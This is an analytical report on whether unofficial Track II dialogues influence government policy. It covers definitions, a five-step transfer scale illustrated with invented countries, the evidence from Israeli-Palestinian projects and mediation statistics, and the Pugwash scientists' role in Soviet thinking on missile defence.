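# Whether Track II Dialogues Reach Official Policy: The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Risk Talks

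## Track II dialogues and what transfer to policy means

Track II diplomacy is unofficial discussion between private citizens of rival states, or of opposing sides in a conflict, about matters their governments decide. Participants are usually academics, think-tank researchers, and retired diplomats and military officers. They have no mandate to negotiate and cannot commit their governments. Well-known examples include the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957, and the private contacts that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Since 2019, organisers have used the same format for talks on the risks of artificial intelligence.

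Track I is official diplomacy, meaning talks between governments conducted by people with the authority to agree terms. This includes talks through a secret government envoy, often called "back channel" diplomacy. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which funds and studies work on conflict abroad, notes in *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* that people often use the same term for unofficial dialogues.

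Track 1.5 lies between the two. Serving officials attend these unofficial talks in a personal capacity, alongside outside experts. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, reserves the name Track II for exchanges without direct government involvement. In practice the boundary is blurred. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes participants who have nothing to do with official life, others who hold no office but are very close to their governments, and officials "acting in their private capacity". The difference matters a good deal for influence, because a serving official can report directly to her ministry, while a professor has to find someone there who will listen.

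### Where the term comes from

People held Track II dialogues before the practice had that name. The term first appeared in print in the winter 1981–82 issue of *Foreign Policy*, in *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, an article by the psychiatrist William Davidson and the American diplomat Joseph Montville (1981). The article was mainly about the psychology of hostile nations. As the Context Institute summarises the argument, official diplomats must assume the worst about an adversary's intentions, and when both sides do so, hostility can escalate in a chain reaction. Private citizens can assume the best. The article's premise was that people in a conflict will respond to "good will and reasonableness" if someone appeals to them.

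Montville later made the claim more modest. In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), he quotes a 1987 essay in which he insisted that unofficial talks are "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments. On this later view, the talks are meant to help leaders by exploring possible solutions privately and without bargaining, and to prepare public opinion so that leaders can more safely take risks for peace. Sources differ slightly on when each definition appeared. Jones dates to 1981 a widely repeated definition about "unofficial, informal interaction" between adversaries that aims to develop strategies and influence opinion, but Montville, in Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy*, places nearly the same words in his chapter of a later State Department book.

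Montville was writing for sceptical colleagues. American suspicion of private diplomacy goes back at least to the Logan Act of 1799, which Congress passed after a Dr Logan went to Paris on his own initiative to discuss relations with the French government. Jones reports that many diplomats of Montville's day thought unofficial dialogues irrelevant or a nuisance, and he regrets that the name includes the word "diplomacy", since the participants represent nobody. The suspicion has eased, and a practitioner quoted by Carnegie Corporation of New York says that officials now ask for advice from such meetings, though some, especially in the Middle East, still regard them as "unnecessary background noise".

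The meaning of the term has also widened. From the 1990s, peacebuilding organisations applied it to a broad range of civil-society projects, many of which had little contact with ministers. Thania Paffenholz therefore separates two generations of Track II, according to *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022). The founders' version is closer to what practitioners now call Track 1.5, and the newer version is broader. The dialogues that matter for nuclear weapons, cyber operations and AI mostly belong to the older kind, in which experts and former officials hope government will listen to them.

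### A typical meeting

Jones warns that no two of these processes are the same, so any general description is a composite. The convener is usually a university institute, a think tank or a small specialist organisation, often led by someone who used to work in government. Money comes from philanthropic foundations and governments. USIP alone had funded more than 100 dialogue projects by 2016, and official diplomats sometimes sponsor a dialogue they do not attend. Some series are short, while others run for decades. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP) says that its meetings on the Taiwan Strait have continued since the missile crisis of the mid-1990s, and that it holds them regularly so that new ideas can take hold over time.

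Track II meetings usually have 15 to 20 participants, with a skilled and impartial third party in the chair, according to Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar's *Track 2 Dialogues* (2023). They also describe a common sequence, in which participants first state their grievances, often angrily. Participants then explain the fears and needs behind their positions and look for any that the two sides share. Finally, they work on a specific problem together and plan what to do with the result. Arms-control specialists will spend less time on grievances than members of communities at war, but they move from positions to a joint problem in a similar way.

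A Track II dialogue may produce a joint paper, a map or a list of options, but not a treaty. Sometimes it produces nothing written, and participants leave only with knowledge of how the other side thinks and whom to call. Much of this is reported to governments, and participants should expect that. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a guide for donors, advises organisers to warn participants beforehand that some of their counterparts may pass on everything they hear, and to go through doubtful claims with participants afterwards.

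### New ideas and trust

Founders Pledge lists seven ways that talks among people without official authority might change a government's behavior, from raising the profile of a neglected issue to keeping a communication channel open for a crisis. Most of them rest on one of two mechanisms.

One way Track II dialogues can influence policy is by supplying ideas. Official negotiators work under instructions, and any option they raise may look like a concession. Unofficial participants understand what worries their governments but can discuss an arrangement without offering it. If experts from each side find that a particular limit or form of inspection would satisfy both governments, they have learned something that official talks might have taken years to uncover. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outsiders do technical work that governments would otherwise have to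 do themselves or leave undone.

This account depends on four conditions. Participants must know their own side's real concerns, though a former official's knowledge goes out of date. The idea must be new to the officials who matter, or come with new information about how the other side would receive it. Someone must be able to deliver it to them. Most importantly, the obstacle must be a shortage of acceptable options. If a government understands the options and wants none of them, a better paper will not help.

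The other mechanism is trust. This idea comes from the hypothesis in social psychology that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice under the right conditions: equal status, a common task, a chance to get to know each other, and support from norms and institutions. Participants who meet repeatedly learn to tell a threat from a clumsy phrase. They may come to believe that the other side would keep an agreement, and they can vouch for that belief at home.

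Here the assumptions are harder to satisfy. First, contact has to change the participants, and Fisher and colleagues find that most dialogues shift how they think and feel. Second, the change has to last after participants return home. Their evidence on this is contradictory, with some studies reporting that the gains reverse, particularly if the conflict continues. Third, the trust has to pass to someone who did not take part. Montville called this a dilemma and did not claim to have solved it. A minister can read a proposal, but she cannot acquire a retired colonel's confidence in his counterpart by reading about it, so she can only decide how far to rely on the colonel.

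A weaker version of the trust account avoids part of the difficulty. In *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, Dalia Dassa Kaye argues that people can keep a thoroughly negative image of an adversary and still change their minds about the value of cooperating with it. Her example is French–German reconciliation after the Second World War, which began without the French first coming to like Germans. If she is right, friendship between participants is a poor measure of a dialogue compared with changes in what they think cooperation would achieve.

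Organisers tend to design for one mechanism or the other. Over 30 per cent of the USIP-funded projects aimed to produce proposals that official talks could use, while more than half aimed to build relationships. The two can also conflict. In *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, an early statement of the method, Kelman and Cohen raised the possibility that what it takes to change participants conflicts with what it takes to carry the change into policy. The problem arises in choosing whom to invite. A scholar with no official ties is freer to think aloud and change position but has less access to policymakers afterwards, while an adviser close to the minister has that access but may stay near the official line.

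### Transfer, and what it can contribute

In a 2005 definition quoted by Paffenholz and Hashem, Ronald Fisher used "transfer" to mean the way effects such as changed attitudes, and products such as a framework for negotiation, move from unofficial meetings into official decisions. Cuhadar and Paffenholz's *Transfer 2.0* (2020) extended the term to "downward" movement into public opinion. Here, transfer means only the passage of ideas, information or relationships from an unofficial dialogue into official negotiation or policy.

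Transfer in that sense can be a contribution to process or to outcome. A process contribution helps official talks start or run. For example, unofficial contact may show each government that the other is willing to talk, or give future negotiators some practice with each other. An outcome contribution shapes the terms that governments agree or the policy that one of them adopts. Cuhadar (2009), in *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy*, compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on each separately and found more success with process than with outcome.

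Trust and ideas can each affect either the process of negotiations or their outcome. A good idea for an agenda may get talks started without affecting what they produce. Trust between two negotiators may lead them to accept lighter inspection than they would otherwise have demanded, which changes the terms.

### Five steps from the meeting to the policy

Talk of transfer easily becomes vague. Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed people involved in peace efforts in Yemen and Syria and found that even the interviewees' examples of success tended to lack detail and to suggest uncertainty about what the word meant. *Transfer Effects from Problem-Solving Workshops to Negotiations* (Fisher 2020) addresses this vagueness with a model of eight consecutive components. The scale below is coarser, was created for this report, and has no standing in the research literature. It has five steps so that each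 corresponds to a kind of evidence that someone could in principle find. Later sections report which step each case reached.

| Step | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dialogue produces something: a proposal, new information, a working relationship | A joint paper, minutes, participants' notes |
| 2 | A participant carries it to officials | A dated letter, memo or briefing |
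| 3 | Officials take notice | Government files that discuss it, a request for more, officials' own accounts |
| 4 | Officials act on it | A changed negotiating position, an order, an agreement |
| 5 | The policy lasts | Compliance after a crisis or a change of leaders |

An invented case shows how the scale works. Arvia and Belmor both test missiles without warning over the narrow sea between them. Twice in one year, Belmor's air defences mistake a test for an attack. A university in a third country uses a foundation's money to invite nine people from each side to a meeting. In three days they write a two-page proposal under which each navy would notify the other 24 hours before a launch, using a telephone line the two coastguards already share. The written proposal puts the case at step one, and it stays there if the participants do nothing more with it.

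A retired Arvian admiral gives the paper to the deputy defence minister, who once served under her, and a Belmori physicist presents it to officials in his foreign ministry, which is step two. The deputy minister asks his staff whether a day's notice would reveal anything about the tests, and Belmor's foreign ministry sends the physicist's summary to the general staff for comment. Officials on both sides have now taken notice, which is step three. Eight months later the governments open talks and sign an arrangement requiring 24 hours' notice, which is step four. Arvia then elects a new government, and a collision at sea sours relations for a year, but both navies keep sending the notices, so the case reaches step five.

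The 24-hour period came out of the meeting, so this is an outcome contribution. The admiral could instead have brought home no paper, only the news that Belmor's officers fear a false alarm as much as Arvia's do. If that news had led the ministers to open talks, and their own staffs had settled on six hours, the steps would have been the same, but the meeting would have made a process contribution.

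In a Track 1.5 meeting the early steps can merge, since the deputy minister might have been in the room. A proposal can also advance further in one country than in the other. If Belmor's foreign ministry had ignored the physicist, the proposal would have reached step three in one capital and stopped at step two in the other, and an arrangement that needs both governments would probably have failed.

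The scale is seriously limited because it traces an idea's path towards policy but does not measure counterfactual influence, the difference a dialogue made compared with what would have happened anyway. Suppose Arvia's defence ministry had finished its own plan for launch notices a month before the university sent its invitations. The admiral's paper could still have passed through every step, with a memo to prove each one, and the result would have been much the same without her. Counterfactual influence therefore needs a separate argument in every case. Fisher concedes that the exact contributions of such workshops to peace processes are "likely unknowable", which is a reason to look for rough answers and state how uncertain they are.

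A dialogue that reaches only a low step can still be valuable to everyone who took part, even if it changes no policy. If the paper had simply been filed away, the admiral would still understand why Belmor's radar crews panic, and the physicist would still have a colleague across the water. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, distinguishes "microobjectives", which are changes in the people who attend, from "macrogoals", which are changes in the conflict itself. He complains that most organisers leave the macrogoals undefined and do not explain how the microobjectives would bring them about. The test for each case is whether something from the dialogue reached officials who acted on it, and whether they would have done the same without the meeting.

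## How often transfer happens and how it is measured

A transfer rate would be the share of dialogues whose results reached officials or changed what officials did. No published study appears to give that figure for any defined group of dialogues. Researchers have counted the dialogues in one conflict, collected cases in which transfer worked, compared mediators statistically, and asked participants what they thought they had achieved. This evidence is useful, but it cannot support an estimate such as "one dialogue in ten influences policy".

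### The 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects

In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) came closest to counting how many dialogues took place, the total needed to calculate a rate of transfer. Working with two colleagues in 2005 and 2006, they listed unofficial projects that had brought Israelis and Palestinians together between 1992 and 2004, excluding work between Jews and Arabs inside Israel. They showed the list to pioneers of such dialogue in the region, who could correct it and fill gaps. The final list had 79 projects. They coded each one by year, type of participant, and whether its organisers mainly wanted better relationships or a concrete product, such as ideas for a peace agreement or a plan for sharing water. They then interviewed 19 organisers and held two workshops, one in Istanbul for ten people who worked with ordinary citizens and one in Washington for ten who worked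 with academics and other elites.

| Participants | Aim: relationships | Aim: a proposal or product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassroots | 27 (34%) | 1 (1%) | 28 |
| Elite or professional | 13 (16%) | 38 (48%) | 51 |
| Total | 40 | 39 | 79 |

Three-quarters of the elite projects aimed to produce a proposal or product, and all but one of the grassroots projects aimed to build relationships. The labels describe organisers' aims, not results, so the 38 elite projects in the right-hand column did not necessarily succeed.

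The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. In the same article, a chart of the projects by period adds up to 44 that sought a proposal or product, 31 that sought relationships and 4 that sought both, while the table has 39 and 40. Even if the table counts all four mixed projects under relationships, at least five others must have changed category, and Çuhadar and Dayton do not explain why. The participant counts differ less, with 52 elite, 25 grassroots and 2 mixed projects in a chart and 51 and 28 in the table. Each set of counts totals 79. Percentages calculated from these columns could easily be off by several points.

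Organisers who wanted to influence officials directly described five ways of going about it:

- sending recommendations or information to decision makers
- choosing the "right" participants, meaning people with influence, a representative position or particular skills
- involving international participants and third parties who might have leverage
- giving the group a continuing function, such as advising on policy
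- lobbying and advocacy

Most organisers relied on selecting participants carefully. But most had only "vague notions" of how these well-placed people would bring about change once they went home, and most showed little interest in learning how official decisions get made. They also disagreed about whom to invite. One organiser wanted only senior elites, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third recommended journalists. Çuhadar and Dayton describe these beliefs as untested propositions.

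Inviting an influential person makes it possible for a proposal to reach step two of the five-step scale, where a participant carries it to officials, but that person still has to ask for the meeting and make the case. Some organisers did more of this work themselves. An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried out some of its ideas at the negotiating table, but the summit failed, so the ideas did not become part of an agreement.

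Çuhadar and Dayton judge that contacting mediators and negotiators directly, and getting participants onto official teams, were the most effective methods. They add that official negotiators must be open to outside information, a condition drawn from Çuhadar's earlier comparison of Israeli–Palestinian initiatives. This advice is sensible, but it rests on a few cases from one conflict.

### One list, many rates

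Çuhadar and Dayton do not name the 79 projects, so readers cannot tell whether they include the Oslo channel, which led to the 1993 accord. It would qualify by date, and they describe it as starting with unofficial meetings between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization. They might equally have left it out as secret official diplomacy. If Oslo is taken as the one clear success, the share of projects that led to a signed accord is one in 79, or 1.3 per cent, if the list includes it, and may be zero if it does not.

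She also has to choose a denominator. Some projects, such as summer camps for teenagers, were never meant to produce a treaty. If she counts only the 38 elite projects that sought a proposal or product, the rate rises to 2.6 per cent. If she counts only the ten projects from the period before the accord, it is 10 per cent, and for the seven of those that sought a proposal or product, it is 14 per cent. The last two figures are misleading because nobody would pick out that period without already knowing that Oslo happened in it.

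The definition of success affects the measured transfer rate even more than the choice of denominator does. For illustration, the table below assumes that participants in 19 of the 38 elite projects briefed officials, and that officials showed real interest in eight of those cases. It also assumes that the Oslo channel is on the list.

| What counts as success | Projects | Share of all 79 | Share of the 38 |
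|---|---|---|---|
| A participant briefed officials (step two) | 19 (invented) | 24% | 50% |
| Officials took notice (step three) | 8 (invented) | 10% | 21% |
| The two sides signed an accord (step four) | 1 (Oslo) | 1.3% | 2.6% |

An advocate could report a success rate of 50 per cent and a critic 1.3 per cent, both from correct counts. A stricter critic could report zero by requiring that the policy last (step five), because the Oslo process had broken down by the end of 2000. That would be harsh, since the Palestinian Authority outlived the negotiations. The table also doesn't account for counterfactual influence, and all 19 briefings might have told officials things they already knew.

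The right denominator for the transfer rate depends on the question. A foundation deciding whether to pay for an expert dialogue should look at the record of expert dialogues that aimed to influence policy. A historian studying how much unofficial contact contributed to peace needs all 79 projects and possibly others, since *Transfer 2.0* extends the study of transfer to other forms of participation in peace talks.

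### Missing failures and hidden successes

The most detailed evidence for transfer comes from cases that scholars picked because transfer had happened. Fisher (2005), in *Paving the Way*, collected nine studies of "interactive conflict resolution", the field's name for small problem-solving meetings under an impartial third party. According to the Library of Congress catalogue, they cover Indonesia and Malaysia, the Israelis and Palestinians, Lebanon, Mozambique, South Africa, Tajikistan, Moldova, Georgia and South Ossetia, and Peru and Ecuador. Çuhadar and Dayton summarise Fisher as concluding that such meetings often help peacemaking overall. But the book's introduction is titled "Analyzing Successful Transfer Effects" and, according to its abstract, aims to present the strongest available evidence of success. The nine cases therefore can't show what share of attempts succeed.

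Nine well-documented successful cases can show that transfer is possible and how an idea travelled from a seminar room to a ministry, but not what separates success from failure. If all nine dialogues included somebody close to a national leader, we would learn very little from that unless the failed dialogues lacked such a person. Çuhadar and Dayton's interviews suggest that many failed dialogues had one too, because choosing influential people was the usual strategy across the field.

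Some contributors were also writing about their own work. Herbert Kelman, the Harvard psychologist who wrote the chapter on the Israeli–Palestinian case, had been bringing the two sides together since the 1980s. He knew more about those meetings than almost anyone else, but he also had more reason than most to believe they mattered.

Secrecy makes it hard for researchers to get a fairer sample. Paffenholz and Hashem found that very few organisations working on Yemen and Syria publish much about their participants, results or attempts to reach negotiators. Several interviewees talked about their programmes but would not let them summarise or quote the material. There are good reasons for secrecy, since participants can face threats and reprisals, but Paffenholz and Hashem also point to competition between the organisations.

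Secrecy can make transfer look either rarer or more common than it is. A minister who got an idea from a private meeting with the enemy may prefer to present it as his own. A dialogue that achieved nothing often leaves no public account, since neither the organisers nor the donors gain much by writing one. Even the list of 79 projects depended on what Çuhadar and Dayton could find out and what the region's pioneers remembered, so it would miss any dialogue that stayed secret. Governments also tend to keep their files closed for decades, so evidence that officials took notice of a proposal arrives late, and the best-documented cases are usually old.

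When documents are missing, researchers ask the participants, who usually lose track of a proposal once it reaches the people who could adopt it. One of Paffenholz and Hashem's interviewees had joined a short-lived group of Syrian experts, who gave their recommendations to the UN envoy. The envoy passed them to the government and opposition delegations. The interviewee guessed that the government had "binned" them and that the opposition might have used a few, but admitted having no information either way. On the five-step scale, the case reached step two, and the interviewee did not know whether it had reached step three.

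Asking people on only one side narrows the view further. De Vries and Maoz (2013), in *Tracking for peace*, explored the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants in talks with Palestinians to identify what limits the influence of such talks. They note that scholars have rarely examined how these meetings affect political reality. Participants can describe well the obstacles they met themselves, such as a contact who stopped answering calls, but they know much less about discussions inside their own government, and less still about those inside the other side's. If a Palestinian adviser had taken up a proposal that Israeli officials ignored, the Israelis who helped draft it might never have found out.

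Written evidence can also contradict what people remember. None of the detailed success stories Paffenholz and Hashem heard was about an initiative led by women. Yet they report that women leaders supplied wording on women's participation that later appeared in a UN Security Council statement on Syria in August 2015. This is some of the firmest evidence in their study, since anyone can date the two texts and compare them. A study that relied only on the detailed interviews would have missed it. Diplomats might still have written something similar without the help.

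A funder with many projects, such as USIP, could measure transfer better by listing its dialogues before their results are known. Following Paffenholz and Hashem's framework, each organiser would state at the outset what the dialogue is meant to pass on, to whom, and how. After five or ten years, researchers would question the officials named as targets, including those who never replied. This would produce a real transfer rate, at least for projects whose organisers agreed to take part.

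### Dialogues in good times and bad

Even a complete list would not show what the dialogues caused, because periods with dialogues also differ in other ways from periods without them. Over 20 years, for example, relations between Arvia and Belmor, the two invented countries with the missile tests, might be thawing in ten years and frozen in the other ten.

| Years | With a dialogue | Followed by an agreement | Without a dialogue | Followed by an agreement |
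|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thawing (10) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Frozen (10) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| All 20 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Dialogue made no difference in this example. The chance of an agreement was one half in the thawing years and zero in the frozen years, with or without a dialogue. In the bottom row, agreements are four times as likely with a dialogue because the thaw produced the agreements and also made visas, funding and willing participants easier to find, so dialogues were more common in those years.

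The Israeli–Palestinian numbers fit this pattern. Of the 44 projects in the chart that sought a proposal or product, 7 came before Oslo, 28 in the interim period when official negotiations were under way, and 9 after the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. The interim period lasted about seven years and the later one about four, but the number of these projects per year still fell by roughly half. Organisers had fewer negotiators to help in the later period. There were 14 relationship-building projects in each of these two periods.

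The bias can also make dialogues look less effective than they are. Some start because official talks have collapsed, and they will compare poorly with dialogues that had negotiators ready to listen. Paffenholz and Hashem write that transfer in Yemen and Syria has "largely not been successful", and they mainly blame the stalled official processes. One organiser described working closely with the UN envoy for Yemen, whose office suggested questions for meetings and sent observers to them, but there were no negotiations for the meetings to feed into. A low transfer rate in such a place is poor evidence of how well the organisers did their job, so it would be a mistake to discount every claimed success by a fixed percentage.

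Statisticians have a partial remedy for this problem, and Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, applied it to mediation. He presents this as the first study to test the effectiveness of official and unofficial mediators across a large number of cases. Conflicts that attract mediators are not a random sample of all conflicts, so he used a selection model named after the economist James Heckman. In its standard form the model has two equations. One estimates how likely a conflict is to get a mediator at all, and the other estimates how well mediation goes in the conflicts that do. The expected result for a mediated conflict is then

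E(result | mediated) = xβ + ρσλ

Here xβ is the part of the result that measured features explain, such as whether the mediator was official, and σ is the spread that those features leave unexplained. The correlation ρ links the unmeasured factors that attract mediators with those that help them succeed. The last term, λ, comes from the first equation and is large when a conflict got a mediator even though one was unlikely. If such conflicts had some hidden advantage, perhaps two leaders who privately wanted a way out, then ρ is positive, and the extra term keeps that advantage from being counted as the mediator's effect. The method is most reliable when some factor affects whether a conflict gets a mediator but not whether the mediation succeeds, and such factors are hard to find in diplomacy.

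With this correction, Böhmelt found that official mediation tended to be the most effective, which he attributes to governments' greater leverage and resources. He also found that official and unofficial efforts together can do better than either alone, which supports using unofficial work to supplement diplomacy.

*The Effectiveness of Tracks of Diplomacy Strategies in Third-Party Mediation* (Böhmelt, 2011) is limited as evidence about transfer in two ways. The correction, as Böhmelt describes it, deals with which conflicts receive mediation. If governments also pick the promising conflicts and leave the hopeless ones to charities, unofficial mediators will look worse than they are unless the model accounts for that choice too. More importantly, the study is about whether mediation works, and a Track II dialogue between nuclear experts is usually not an attempt to mediate. It can succeed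 completely by changing one paragraph in a negotiating brief, which would probably never show up in a measure of how conflicts end. Böhmelt still wrote in 2011 that scholars know little about how effective third-party mediation is.

### Whether rare successes can justify the rest

People who fund dialogues can reasonably argue that, even if most change no policy, a few successes are valuable enough to justify paying for the failures. The usual examples are large ones. USIP opens its primer on Track II with the Oslo Accords, and arms-control specialists often mention the Soviet change of position on missile defence after talks with American scientists.

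The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose that 79 dialogues cost $500,000 each, and that one leads to an agreement worth $1 billion to the two societies while the other 78 achieve nothing (all figures are invented). The agreement is then worth about 25 times the $39.5 million spent on the whole set, and one success in 2,000 dialogues would be enough to break even. A success rate of 1 per cent is therefore a weak objection on its own.

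The dialogue deserves credit only for the amount by which it made the agreement, worth a billion dollars, more likely. If the two governments had a 90 per cent chance of reaching the same terms without it, the dialogue added 10 percentage points, or $100 million, and the funder is still well ahead. If their chance was 97 per cent, it added $30 million, and the set of 79 made a loss. The break-even point is about four percentage points. The case for funding therefore depends heavily on what would have happened without the one famous success, which is the hardest thing to establish. An agreement that collapses is also worth less than one that lasts, and a dialogue that does harm lowers the total return. Several organisers may claim credit for the same agreement, and a funder who adds up their claims will count it more than once.

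A run of failures can hardly ever refute the argument. If the true rate were one success in 2,000, 79 dialogues would produce no successes about 96 per cent of the time, so such a record could hardly distinguish that rate from zero. It can only rule out high rates. If the true rate were one in 20, for example, there would be less than a 2 per cent chance of 79 failures in a row. Even one success in 79 leaves the true rate very uncertain. If the projects were independent trials, which they were not, that result would be compatible with a rate anywhere from well under 0.1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent. Dialogues would be among the most cost-effective tools in diplomacy at the upper end of that range, but might not be worth their cost at the lower end.

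A funder can judge dialogues by their early steps, which are more common than agreements and easier to check, without waiting for 2,000 dialogues to end. A proposal that nobody takes to an official can lead to a large success only by luck. The funder can ask whether participants briefed anyone, whether the officials asked for more, and whether either government had any interest in a deal at the time. Much actual practice looks weak by this standard, since most of the organisers Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed could not explain clearly how their participants would bring about change. The prospect of a rare, large success is a good reason to fund a dialogue whose participants have a known route to officials willing to listen, but a weak reason to fund one whose organisers hope that a route will appear later.

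## Persuading government advisers: Pugwash and missile defence

People who believe that Track II dialogues can change a great power's policy usually cite the Pugwash conferences. In the 1960s, American scientists used the conferences and private meetings around them to persuade Soviet colleagues that defences against nuclear missiles would make war more likely. Some of those colleagues had access to the Soviet leadership. In May 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which confined such defences to two sites in each country.

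A meeting can affect policy when foreign experts persuade a participant, the participant advises leaders at home, and the leaders change position. In the missile defence case, there is good evidence that participants were persuaded but limited evidence that they advised their leaders, and there is a serious rival explanation for the leaders' decision.

### The conferences

Pugwash began as a response to the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific went wrong and dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat. The crew fell ill and one man died. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had also signed, urging scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and discuss the danger. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries met at Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who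 had an estate there, paid for the meeting.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) lists the founders' aims as influencing governments, keeping scientists in touch with each other, and educating the public. The organisers invited people as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. In 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security policy, and hardly any of them knew one another. The claim that Pugwash made a difference is therefore more plausible than the same claim about a dialogue among people who already met elsewhere.

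Pugwash was also cheap. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) reports that the American group thought it needed $50,000 for 1963, which it puts at very roughly $500,000 in today's money, and that the group took in only $21,000 in 1964. The total cost was higher, because the host countries' science academies paid for the conferences during the 1960s.

### Why missile defences looked dangerous

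An anti-ballistic missile intercepts an incoming nuclear missile before it reaches its target. The American scientists objected to such missiles because of their effect on deterrence, the idea that neither side attacks because enough of the other's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker in return. A defence that could stop those surviving weapons would remove part of the reason not to attack.

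Suppose that each country has 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's. (These figures are invented.) The remaining 200 could still devastate the attacker, so neither side attacks. Now let both countries build a defence that can stop 200 warheads. The number that get through in retaliation is

sN − D

where N is the victim's arsenal, s is the share of it that survives the attack, and D is the number of warheads the defence can stop. Without defences, 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 warheads get through. With them, the number is 200 − 200 = 0. Yet the same defence would stop only a fifth of an opening attack by 1,000 warheads. The country that strikes first escapes retaliation, and the country that waits loses the ability to retaliate, so in a crisis each government has a reason to fire before the other does. Strategists describe a situation without that temptation as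 having "crisis stability".

Missile defences also give rival countries a reason to build more warheads. If a fifth of a country's warheads would survive a surprise attack, it needs 1,000 to get 200 through. If its rival can stop 200 warheads, the country needs 400 survivors, and so an arsenal of 2,000. It would probably build the extra 1,000 even if the defence worked badly, as long as its planners feared that it might work.

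Together, these two arguments make the case that missile defences undermine strategic stability. Both assume that the purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter, which many people at Pugwash did not accept. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews of new historical work on Pugwash, describe objections from Japanese and Soviet members. Japanese members wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and some thought that relying on them to prevent war betrayed the Russell–Einstein manifesto. Soviet members did not at first accept deterrence either. Soviet military planners still aimed to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, and crisis stability has little appeal for a government with that plan. The American argument was therefore unfamiliar to most Soviet scientists, so any who came to agree with it had probably changed their minds.

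### Persuading the Soviet scientists

The Americans had worked out their objections to missile defence at home before they took them to Pugwash. The conferences gave them repeated chances to argue their case in person with Soviet colleagues, but did not produce a new policy idea.

The fullest account is *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party and the foreign ministry. His best evidence concerns the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, who in January 1964 was deeply sceptical of the American case against missile defence. Later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists, he was noticeably more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings.

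The two witnesses had an interest in the story, since they belonged to the group that had tried to persuade him, and the sources differ somewhat on what he thought. But the witnesses agree with each other, and they place the change within a single year. Evidence of a private change of opinion in a closed society is rarely much better than this, though it is direct evidence about only one man. Other Soviet scientists probably moved the same way, because they heard the same arguments from the same people, but few of them left any record of their views.

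Large conferences were a poor place for this kind of persuasion. Pugwash grew quickly, and its twentieth-anniversary meeting had 223 participants. Bernd Kubbig, a German political scientist, concludes in *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) that the scientists needed smaller and more effective ways to work together. At the 1960 conference in Moscow, participants proposed a US–Soviet study group on arms control. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975. Evangelista also considers the meetings outside the main conferences crucial, because they gave the Americans enough time with the same few people.

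Pugwash still deserves some credit for the side meetings, because it had introduced the scientists to one another. American officials did not always support such contacts. In the early 1960s the State Department barred scientists who advised the US arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

Soviet scientists might have come to oppose missile defence without these meetings. They could read the American debate in journals, and some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash turned against missile defence after reading American arguments and thinking about the technology themselves. Evangelista describes these people as unusually independent critics of Soviet policy. Most scientists would have been harder to convince from a distance. American articles discussed what was good for the United States, while an American at a meeting could explain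 why limiting missile defence would suit the Soviet Union. Soviet readers also couldn't tell whether an American author was sincere, but someone who had known the author for several years could judge. The meetings therefore probably changed opinions that reading alone would have changed later or not at all.

### From the scientists to the leadership

A small group made the Soviet decisions that led to the treaty. It included the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin, and the members of a commission on arms control. Evangelista shows that scientists who attended Pugwash had personal or institutional ties to this group. Some of their superiors in the Academy of Sciences had even closer ties to the leaders, who respected them.

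The Soviet government chose its delegates and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. Its control was probably also useful, because it meant the Americans met people Moscow already trusted. Dissidents would have been easier to convince but much less able to influence the government afterwards.

American accounts credit two senior physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade the Soviet government. Artsimovich ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Academy and head of the Soviet Pugwash group. But there is hardly any evidence that a Pugwash scientist argued against missile defence directly to a Soviet leader. The best-documented similar advice came from the Academy's president, who presumably discussed arms control with the Pugwash scientists. He argued for concentrating on deterrence at an important meeting,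 but the meeting was about offensive weapons.

In September 1972 Millionshchikov wrote a memorandum to the Academy's governing body on the results of fifteen years of Pugwash. It shows what the Soviet group wanted its sponsors to believe, but it is much weaker evidence of what Brezhnev had heard in 1968. Evangelista calls it particularly valuable for understanding the movement's impact on Soviet policy, but he also says that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support. Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the two governments signed the treaty, when anyone asking for money would have claimed as much credit as he plausibly could. The title also marks the document as a draft.

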